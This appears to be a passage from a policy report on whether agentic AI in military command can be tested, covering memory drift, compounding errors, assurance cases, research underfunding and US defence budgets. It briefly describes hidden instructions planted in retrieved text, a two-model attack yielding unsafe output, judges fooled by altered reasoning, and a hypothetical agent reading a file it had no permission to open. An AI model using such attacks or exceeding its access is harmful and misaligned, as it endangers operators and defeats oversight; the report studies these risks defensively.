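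## Can AI agents that plan, remember and delegate be validated?

The trial counts in the last section apply to a classifier that doesn't change between trials. An AI agent may choose its own sources, remember earlier missions and delegate to other agents, so the system in the field can differ from the one that passed the test even if nobody has changed the software. Richard and colleagues conclude that published test methods can't support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably in military command. They think narrower claims are possible, but only if experimental methods mature.

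### The 2026 study and its limits

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They asked what each method assumes about the system under test, and kept an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied it. This left eight assumptions, which they compared with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and delegation. They also interviewed a dozen experts in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, for 30 to 60 minutes each.

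The study included no experiments, so its conclusion that agents strain existing methods comes from comparing descriptions of the agents with descriptions of the methods. Its interviewees were recruited through personal contacts. Classified programmes may have already solved some of the problems, and documents rarely capture the informal know-how of people who work on test ranges. Where the study finds no method, an unpublished one may still exist.

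### What testers take for granted

Testers can't test every case, so they choose some to represent the rest. Richard and colleagues sort the assumptions behind this practice into four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Behaviour falls into known classes that testers can sample | The agent makes up new plans as it runs |
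| Specification | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| Specification | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools or agents join after the test |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent | Each step feeds the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
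| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composition | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | The agent adapts, delegates and works faster than the operator can follow |

The study illustrates the specification problem with an imaginary agent that assigns units across a theatre of war. The agent proposes transferring a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack, removing the unit that screens it. Testers using a common method would put both moves in the class "unit reassignment", test one and assume that the result covers the other. A careful tester could split the class, but would first have to think of every feature that makes a move dangerous.

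Agents also choose many of their own inputs. If a naval agent queries different radars in fog than in clear weather, testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the choice of radar changed its performance. An enemy may also hide instructions in the text an agent retrieves, and a check on the text's format would miss them.

An agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group is hard to validate because its memory keeps changing after it is tested. Each new watch officer inherits a picture that mixes the agent's inferences with what the sensors observed. If the agent guessed on Monday that a contact was a fishing boat, the guess may look like an established fact by Wednesday. No rule calls for a new test, because nobody has changed the software. Engineers could freeze the agent's memory to preserve the system they tested, but the agent would then lose the continuity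 that the navy wanted.

An agent's goals can also shift. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may change its priorities because new intelligence justifies the change or because it has misread the commander's intent, and its output could look the same in both cases.

In the study's example of composition, a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans are based on different positions and timetables, so they fail when combined. Testing each agent alone could not reveal this mismatch. Staff officers might once have noticed it while coordinating the plans, but the planning agent now coordinates them.

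The agent that assigns units is also hard to supervise. It makes recommendations continuously, so officers have the least time to consider each one when the fighting is heaviest. They might approve 99% of its recommendations because nearly all are good, or because approving has become a habit. The approval rate doesn't show which explanation is right, so Richard and colleagues want armed forces to record what officers reject and why, but they did not assess whether testers could show that supervision works. Testers would need to run experiments on people, like those described earlier. They would also need to measure how reliable the agent is before they could judge whether officers trust it the right amount.

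### How errors build up

Suppose an agent drafts a plan in 20 steps, and each step has a 99% chance of success. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so almost one plan in five contains an error. For 99% of plans to be free of errors, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps after which the chance of an error-free run falls to s is

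H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, half of all runs are still free of errors after 69 steps. With p = 0.999, half are still free of errors after 693 steps. Improving the reliability of each step by less than one percentage point therefore allows tasks ten times as long.

In practice, errors may not be independent. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The researchers then varied the number of mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more mistakes, and this was also true of larger models.

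If one error makes the next more likely, 82% of runs still finish without an error, because the error rate rises only after the first error. The remaining runs contain more errors on average. The table assumes a 1% error rate per step until the first error and a constant rate for the rest of the 20 steps.

| Error rate after the first error | Runs with no errors | Average errors in a run that has any | Runs with at most one error |
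|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.1 | 98% |
| 5% | 82% | 1.5 | 93% |
| 20% | 82% | 3.0 | 86% |
| 50% | 82% | 5.9 | 83% |

The last column matters if an officer can find and repair one mistake per plan after the agent has finished. If errors are independent, these repairs raise the share of good plans from 82% to 98%. If the first error raises the subsequent error rate to 20%, they raise the share only to 86%.

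Testers can also go wrong by pooling the steps from all runs, so they need to record each run as a whole. In the 20% case, they would find that 97.3% of steps succeed. If they then assumed that steps fail independently, they would predict that 58% of runs have no errors, when the true share is 82%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not show this effect in Sinha and colleagues' tests, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Many agents now use such models, so this part of the problem may be shrinking. However, the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the mistakes did no harm, whereas a planning agent often has to build on its earlier work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text disrupted a model's running count far more than its handling of individual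 items. These are very simple tasks, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for military planning.

### The weak link in an assurance case

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases (assurance cases about safety) for its nuclear industry in 1965. They are now also used in fields including the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety. Engineers commonly list the hazards first and then argue that each is under control, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains. They also often build the overall case from smaller cases for the components.

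For the naval agent, the claim might be that it passes on an accurate picture at every change of watch. The evidence might be 500 handovers in March, all of them correct. The argument is the reason to think those results also apply to a handover in June. For a fixed program, it might be enough that the same program is running in similar conditions. But this agent's memory has grown since March, so it may no longer behave as it did. The claim is still clear and the 500 results are still accurate, but the results no longer support the claim, which is why Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in the argument.

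The line between argument and evidence is less sharp than this suggests. If testers ran the agent for three months and tested it again in June, they would have better evidence, which would strengthen the argument. The argument therefore looks weak partly because nobody has collected that evidence yet. Richard and colleagues' point is strongest for evidence that testers can't collect in advance, such as how an agent's memory will develop during a future war.

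Combining the cases for individual components into a case for the whole system is also risky for agents. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so 43% isn't an estimate for a command system. But the experiment shows that two components can each pass a safety test and still be unsafe together.

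### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims and leave the authority that fields the system to decide what level of performance is acceptable. One claim is that an agent is reliable in a single role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars similarly define the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle, then test a sample of situations within those limits. A navy might restrict its agent to maintaining the picture on peacetime patrols, with named sensors and no power to recommend strikes, but wartime conditions are harder to specify in advance than driving conditions.

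*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for limiting the task. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two civilian benchmarks. Over that period, reliability improved moderately on simulated airline customer service, which is fairly structured, and hardly at all on open-ended tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure may make consistent behaviour easier, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

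Testers could also judge an agent's whole course of action, called its trajectory. An agent might recommend the right convoy after opening a file it had no permission to read, and a test of only the final answer would miss this. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole trajectory and points out that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic.

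Marking thousands of trajectories by hand is expensive, so developers use language models as judges. Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark to compare such judges with human experts, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions can change a judge's verdict. In another experiment, researchers altered an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use these judges to find trajectories worth examining, but not to certify a system.

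Answer keys written by people need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark they used because those tasks contained errors. On the remaining 26, the models' confidence matched their results much better, because the faulty key had marked some correct answers as wrong.

A third claim is that a separate program will block certain actions before they take effect. For the agent that assigns units, a rule could require an officer's approval before the agent moves any unit that is protecting an attack. Engineers can check the rules mathematically in advance, so the program only has to make a quick comparison while the agent runs. But the program enforces only the rules that somebody thought to write, and "do not endanger the main attack" is much harder to turn into a precise rule than "do not move this unit".

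Such blocking programs may have fewer actions to stop as agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones. Severe violations were rare, but an armed force would still need a blocking program to stop them.

Testers can also measure how much an agent's results vary. They run the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory, and check whether the variation stays within a stated range. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored its consistency as

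consistency = (2q − 1)²

where q is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, as does one that fails every time. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This supports Richard and colleagues' view that one successful run is weak evidence about the next.

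Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, but good calibration isn't enough for an officer deciding which recommendations to check. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help the officer identify the wrong answers. On the open-ended tasks, recent models had not become noticeably better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

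Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Their results are probably optimistic for military use, because the researchers did not test deliberate attacks.

Run-to-run variation also makes groups of agents harder to evaluate. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers who can't distinguish an improvement from chance will also struggle to show that one arrangement is safer than another.

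The remaining claims are mostly about tracing and correcting errors. Testers could give copies of an agent different memories, hold everything else constant and see which memory changes its behaviour. They could also plant known errors in messages between agents and track how far the errors spread. If the vessel that the naval agent guessed was a fishing boat turns out to be a warship, operators must correct every summary, plan and agent that relied on the guess before anyone acts on that guess. They could restore an earlier copy of the memory, but would lose what the agent had learned since. Many of these methods come from recent papers, and nobody has validated them in military command.

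### Evidence that expires

An agent can change without an update, so Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should expire under conditions set in advance, and that somebody should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The evidence might expire on a fixed date, when a new agent or tool joins the system, or when monitoring shows that behaviour has changed. The decision to field an agent would then need regular renewal.

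Other industries already do parts of this. Nuclear plants go through periodic safety reviews, and US medical-device rules allow makers to plan a limited range of changes in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a process that continues throughout a system's life. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time, in case their reliability falls as the world changes. The proposal's less familiar idea is that a change in behaviour could trigger a review even if nobody has changed the software.

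To detect such a change, engineers could keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests, regularly give it a sample of the live agent's inputs, and compare the answers. A difference would show that the live agent had changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

A fixed baseline is important because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline. If an alarm sounds only when accuracy is at least two points lower than the week before, an agent that loses one point a week would fall from 95% to 75% in 20 weeks without setting it off. If the alarm compared the agent with its original 95%, it would sound in the second week.

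Nobody yet knows how large a change should make the evidence expire. If the limit is too strict, testers will waste time on harmless changes, and if it is too loose, the evidence will expire only after the damage is done. Expiry is also hard to apply to rare failures, because testing for them takes so long. If results expired after 90 days, the first ones from the 300-day test described earlier would lapse long before the test ended. Expiring evidence is more practical for claims that testers can recheck within days or weeks. An agent should probably be kept out of any role where it could cause a catastrophe through a failure too rare to recheck that quickly.

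An armed force also has to decide what to do if the evidence expires during a battle. Switching the agent off might be more dangerous than leaving it on, especially if the staff no longer practise doing the work themselves. The force could agree in advance on a narrower role for the agent. The naval agent, for example, could keep displaying sensor reports but stop adding its own inferences, so that officers lose only the information that current evidence doesn't show to be reliable.

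## Do commercial incentives leave this research underfunded?

Private companies lead the development of AI, so they are the obvious candidates to fund experiments on how officers supervise an agent over several months, or how two navies' patrol boats react to each other. Economic theory predicts that they will underfund such research. Their publications fit this prediction well for research on interactions between systems, but less well for research on reliability, which customers are willing to pay for.

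### The public-good argument

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson expected companies to spend less on basic research than it is worth to society. Nobody can predict where the results will be useful, and they often matter most in an industry where the company that paid for them has no products. They may also take decades to pay off, and a company usually can't patent a fact about nature. However, Nelson thought a company with many kinds of product was more likely to find a use for its discoveries.

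In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why a company can't easily solve this problem by selling its results. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Sharing knowledge also costs almost nothing, so society gains most when everybody can use it for free, but then whoever paid for the research earns nothing back.

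Suppose a study of how long operators stay alert while supervising AI agents costs 10. The study is worth 4 to each of five AI companies, which could use it to design better screens, and 8 to a defence ministry. Its total value is 28, so society would be 18 better off if somebody paid for it.

| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Value to each payer | Gain to each payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 10 | 4 | −6 |
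| The ministry | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| All six, equally | 1.67 | 4 (company) or 8 (ministry) | 2.33 or 6.33 |

No party gains by paying for the research alone. All six would gain by sharing the cost, but each would rather let the others pay. If a company refuses to contribute while the other five parties pay 2 each, it gains 4 instead of the 2.33 it would gain by paying an equal share.

Whether anyone funds the study depends on how its value is spread. If it were worth 12 to the ministry, the ministry would pay for it alone and the companies would benefit for free. If the five companies merged, the study would be worth 20 to the new company, which would pay for it. The market for AI models is already fairly concentrated, according to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), which draws on dozens of interviews with companies, investors and officials. The largest companies may therefore fund some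 research that smaller ones would leave to others.

Secrecy can also make a study worth paying for. Suppose a company can take business worth 7 from its competitors by keeping the results secret. The study is then worth 11 to that company, more than its cost of 10, so the company funds it. But the 7 is a loss to other companies, so society spends 10 to gain 4. If all five companies secretly run the same study, they spend 50 in total, none gains an advantage, and the ministry still doesn't see the results. Companies can therefore spend a lot on research and add little to public knowledge.

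### Pressures specific to military AI

Defence is probably a small market for the companies that build the most capable models. These companies can also sell to businesses and consumers, or use AI internally, for example to target advertisements better. Suppose a company gets 2% of its revenue from defence, and better tools for officers would raise its defence sales by a quarter. Its total revenue would rise by 0.5%, which the same engineers could match by raising sales to everybody else by about 0.5%.

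This matters less for companies such as Palantir that do much of their business with governments. But a contractor that builds on another company's model may not be able to inspect or retrain it, so the company with the best commercial reason to do military research may lack the access it needs.

Military failures are often secret, so they do less damage to a company's reputation than public ones. The armed force that used the system can still punish the company by buying elsewhere, if it recognises the failure and has another supplier. Even this pressure is missing when failures are rare, because a system that makes one serious error in 10,000 uses may be in service for a long time before its buyer sees one.

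Publicity may not be enough to prompt published research either. AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits in 2025, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). Yet the five companies in the study had published the equivalent of about two papers on copyright in just over five years.

Weak liability is another possible cause, but stronger liability would not necessarily lead to more research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its product might fail. Strauss and colleagues similarly think companies withhold detailed records of how people use their systems partly because those records could be used against them in court. They propose legal protection for companies that share such data with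 researchers.

US law gives military contractors a further reason not to look for problems. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. A contractor that never studies a danger therefore has nothing to warn about. It is unclear how a court would apply this rule to an AI model, whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely.

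Competition also raises the cost of careful research. If a study costs $1 million but delays a product by three months, and competitors take $6 million of business in that time, the real cost is $7 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which CNAS quotes, warns that competitive pressure may force companies to choose between faster releases and reducing risk. Still, a company will sometimes give up speed when the danger is plain and its own product is the cause. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws.

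Failures between products are different because it may be unclear which company caused them. If one company's planning agent misreads a message from another company's radar agent, each company can blame the other. Delaney and colleagues argue that this uncertainty reduces the threat to a company's reputation and makes effective regulation less likely. Research on these failures might also require competitors to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns. Of all the pressures in this field, this one best fits the public-good argument.

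### What companies publish

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to find out what safety research AI companies were doing. They searched company websites and a preprint server for work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, and assigned each to the category that fitted best. They also judged whether each type of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

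| Research area | Papers | What a company might gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful chatbots, often quickly |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 19 | Appeals to technical recruits; may lead indirectly to better products |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Opens up high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators, but a failed test is embarrassing |
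| Honesty, power-seeking, unlearning and safety by design | 10 | Varies; honest systems are more useful, but new designs may take years |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Possible bad publicity and liability |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Unclear who would get the blame or the credit |
| Control of AI systems that may not share their developer's goals | 0 | Little publicity value |

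The pattern broadly fits the theory, since companies published most where the work also improved their products. But the count of zero papers on interactions understates their work in this area. DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents. Delaney and colleagues excluded this work for reasons such as the lead author's affiliation or the wording of the title. Senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on such interactions.

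The count also leaves out unpublished research, and companies have good reasons not to publish. A paper on robustness might help attackers, and a technique that makes a model both safer and more capable might help competitors. Robustness may therefore be better funded than its ten papers suggest.

The data are now old, and the zero for control soon went out of date. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory funded by philanthropists, developed the idea, and by 2025 Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take more interest if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. This fits the pattern expected of a public good, in which someone with no product to sell pays for the uncertain first step and companies follow once they can see the benefit.

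IAPS then asked researchers which areas deserved more money. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 people to take part between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did. Respondents chose areas they knew from a list of 105 and rated each from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The second was whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25.

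Every area concerning interactions between agents ranked in the top 30. Measurement and evaluation of these interactions ranked seventh (with a score of 18.35), multi-agent security eighth (18.29), and safety and emergent behaviour in groups of agents 11th (17.63). Monitoring of individual agents ranked fourth (19.70). The web summary of IAPS's *Expert Survey* describes multi-agent measurement, oversight and monitoring as "undercapitalized relative to risk".

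The survey asked what more money would achieve, which is the right question for judging whether an area is underfunded. But only six or seven people rated each of the three multi-agent areas above, and people who work on a subject have a reason to say it deserves more money. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't measure how much companies or governments were already spending. Their results are best treated as informed advice about where to look for underfunded research.

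Neither study covers human-machine teaming, so neither can show whether companies neglect it. The survey excluded, by design, research on how technology and society affect each other, and 84% of the respondents who described their expertise worked in machine learning, AI or computer science. Delaney and colleagues also excluded work on the settings in which people use AI.

Strauss and colleagues came closer to measuring research on real use. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at one company, that company received half the credit.

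On this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasion", and found matches in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. None of the search terms were military, so these percentages do not measure how much defence research companies do. They suggest that companies study models before release much more than they study what happens afterwards.

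Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this, but profit can't be the whole explanation, because universities don't sell chatbots and their papers covered these subjects only slightly more often. University researchers may be unable to get the data, because companies keep the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also suggest that concern about future catastrophes has led researchers at both companies and universities to focus more on the model itself than on its everyday uses.

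AI safety as a whole is a sizable research field. ETO's *ai safety*, a tracker from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. Safety's share of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences also rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. These figures don't show how much of the work addresses military operators, opposing machines or tests for combat, so those topics could still be neglected despite the overall growth.

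### Do customers pay for safety anyway?

The market may well fund much of the research armed forces need. Developers first used human feedback in training as a safety technique, then found that it made chatbots far more helpful. Research on human feedback became the largest category in the 2024 count. Robustness also sells, because a hospital, a carmaker or an armed force is unlikely to buy a system that fails whenever conditions change. When research improves both safety and sales, a company has a reason to pay for it even if competitors eventually copy the results.

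Some numbers in Strauss and colleagues' study support this view. About 1.6% of company papers concerned hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, compared with 0.8% of university papers. Medical uses were the subject of only about 0.6% of company papers, but 1.5% of university papers. These percentages are based on small numbers of papers, but they suggest that companies pay more attention to faults that any customer might notice than to problems specific to one profession.

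Business and government buyers may also be more demanding than consumers. CNAS expects them to be more risk-averse, while consumers often can't tell how safe a product is and may not bear all the harm it causes. A bank that loses money because of a bad model can hire experts, negotiate a contract and change supplier. A defence ministry can do the same, and also refuse to field a system until it sees test results. If such customers provide most of the revenue, companies will earn more by investing in reliability.

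CNAS describes this as a tendency but has not measured it. Military buyers don't consistently put safety first either. The Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use, but the Defense Department promotes Agent Network partly for delivering options within seconds. CNAS also warns that rivalry with China could lead the United States to give less priority to the risks of misuse and loss of control. A government in a hurry may prefer a fast system to a safer one that arrives a year later.

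Company safety research is also influential. Papers from the five companies averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for those from the six universities. The leading laboratories employ specialists in security and in alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend). Publishing can also benefit companies, because impressive research attracts recruits. Nelson's argument therefore implies that companies will do less basic research than society would want, not that they will do none.

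### How far the spending reaches

Much of this work helps armed forces indirectly. A model that follows instructions more reliably is a better starting point for a planning agent, and better defences against hidden instructions help a navy as well as a bank. But improving the model leaves other questions unanswered.

Companies have extensive experience relevant to human-machine teaming. Millions of people use their assistants, and records of when programmers accept or reject suggested code could reveal a lot about reliance. Most of these data stay inside the companies. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, covered users of its own app but not businesses that connect to the model through their own software. An armed force would normally connect as those businesses do, and its most important records would be classified.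 It would therefore be hard for either the company, which understands the model, or the armed force, which holds the records of its use, to study the two together.

A company's interests can also differ from an officer's needs. A supplier that charges by use doesn't earn more when an officer correctly ignores its advice. Its designers may remove a step that slows users down, even if that step makes them check the output. Commercial research will probably improve assistants that people use at their own pace, but it is less likely to show how a tired officer with thirty seconds to decide can catch one bad plan in a hundred.

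The commercial incentive to study machine-to-machine interaction depends on who owns the machines. A company that sells teams of agents has a strong reason to make them cooperate, and OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face why it must also stop them from cooperating in the wrong way. The incentive is weaker when agents come from different suppliers. It nearly disappears when they belong to opposing states, because no customer buys both sides' systems and neither side will share its code, even though unstable interactions between these systems could do the most damage.

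Companies spend more on validation than on the other two gaps, at least through evaluations before release. But a company that designs its own evaluation may make it too easy. Delaney and colleagues think hiring outside testers would only partly solve this, because companies may prefer testers whose evaluations are easier to pass. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers may have a reason to understate a model's dangerous capabilities to meet regulatory standards.

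Shared test methods are another public good. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, ranks shared resources and assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities and reports that the field lacks common tools of this kind. A laboratory that developed a rigorous way to validate military agents would pay for the work, but its competitors could use the same method to win contracts.

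### Have laboratories weakened safety engineering?

The AI Now Institute makes a more serious charge than underinvestment, accusing AI companies of replacing established safety engineering with something weaker and offering the result for military use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated two jobs. Technical experts estimate how likely a harm is, and society, through its public institutions, decides how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both jobs themselves.

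They give the example of safety cases. An engineer traditionally uses a safety case to show that a particular system, in a particular setting, meets a limit that somebody else has set. Google DeepMind's safety framework, however, described a robustness target that was itself based on a safety case. A developer that uses the same document to choose a target and to show that its system meets it can choose a target the system already meets.

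"Red-teaming" has also changed its meaning. In computer security, it is a realistic staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders. At AI laboratories, it usually means probing a model for harmful answers and adjusting its safeguards. This can uncover problems, but it doesn't show how often a targeting system will fail in a given place and role. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, which a high score on general puzzles would not satisfy. Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to treat military AI differently.

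They contrast this with Safety Integrity Levels, a scale engineers use to grade how reliably a system must work when needed. The last column of the table below applies the trial arithmetic used earlier for the target classifier.

| Level | Highest permitted chance of failure per use | Error-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
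| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 |

A promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" cannot be placed on this scale because it includes no rate or setting.

The best reply is that laboratories are mostly addressing a different problem. Before releasing a general model, a developer can't know every job it will do, but can check whether it would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company. Older methods were not designed to check for such risks. A laboratory's framework doesn't prevent an armed force from also testing the finished system for its particular job. On this view, laboratories have added a kind of test, and any buyer that accepts it as a substitute for the older kind is at fault.

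Khlaaf and Myers West think this substitution is already happening. They point to Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group that studied generative AI. It evaluated general capabilities and led to a new unit for rapid experimentation. Little was public about that unit's test methods. This suggests but doesn't prove that the department lowered a standard. A stronger reason for concern is that the department's 2024 manual on operational tests excludes generative AI. Without an official method for testing language models, programme managers may fall back on whatever results the supplier provides.

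Defenders of the laboratories can also argue that traditional methods don't yet work for these systems. Nobody knows how to run 29,960 independent trials of an agent whose memory changes between trials. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that careful safety thinking can improve capability evaluations and that some later work makes general safety arguments easier to check, though they say this work still lacks concrete limits on risk. But if nobody can show that a system meets a limit, that is a reason to delay using it in high-consequence roles rather than to relax the limit.

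The two sides disagree more deeply about whether to judge AI against human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, especially when a thousand copies could fail together. But if a well-tested classifier makes far fewer mistakes than crews do, keeping the crews in charge also leads to avoidable deaths. A ministry could reasonably require a system to do better than the crews and also to stay below a fixed limit on its worst failures.

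Fixed limits would also make some of the missing research more profitable. In the earlier example, the study was worth 4 to each company and cost 10. If the ministry refused to buy without the study's evidence, and offered a contract worth an extra 7 to the first company that produced it, that company would gain by paying for the study itself. The ministry could make publication a condition of the contract, so the other four companies would benefit too.

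## Do governments fill the gap?

Defence ministries are the obvious funders for research that would benefit them greatly but that no company has a reason to fund. The US government funds some of it, but its 2027 budget request would increase spending on autonomous weapons far faster than spending on the science behind them. Since 2025 it has also cut the office that checks the armed services' tests, and most of its new evaluation projects test finished products. This section mostly covers the United States because other governments publish much less about their defence research.

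### Money for fielding and money for understanding

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set up in 2025, develops and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. It replaces an earlier drone programme called Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of research and development budget lines, lists $225.9 million for the group in 2026 and a request for $54.6 billion in 2027, about 242 times as much. The 2027 request is also four times the department's whole autonomy and AI portfolio in 2026, which was $13.4 billion according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials have said little about what the group has achieved so far.

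The group may never get most of this money. Only $1.0 billion of the request is discretionary funding, which Congress votes on every year. The other $53.6 billion is mandatory funding, which the department hopes to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the department's total mandatory request at $350 billion. The regular spending bill would move nearly $69 billion of that total to discretionary funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. In its explanatory statement, the committee warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash". Even if Congress granted only the $1.0 billion, the group's budget would more than quadruple.

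The table sets the request beside budget lines for research and testing. The 2026 figures include one-off money from a law passed in 2025.

| Budget line | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 226 | 54,600 | 242 times as much |
| Test and evaluation science and technology | 1,674 | 3,834 | +129% |
| All defence basic research (category 6.1) | 2,401 | 2,145 | −11% |
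| DARPA's basic research | 358 | 388 | +8% |
| Army basic research | 554 | 396 | −29% |
| Army research on personnel and training | 31 | 25 | −17% |
| Three Army lines for AI research and technology | 68 | 0 | −100% |
| Operational test office | 336 | 112 | −67% |

The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) puts the cut to basic research at $207 million rather than $257 million because it leaves out the one-off money. By either figure, basic research funding would shrink while the total research and development budget grew by 63%. Basic research's share of that budget would fall from 1.1% to 0.6%.

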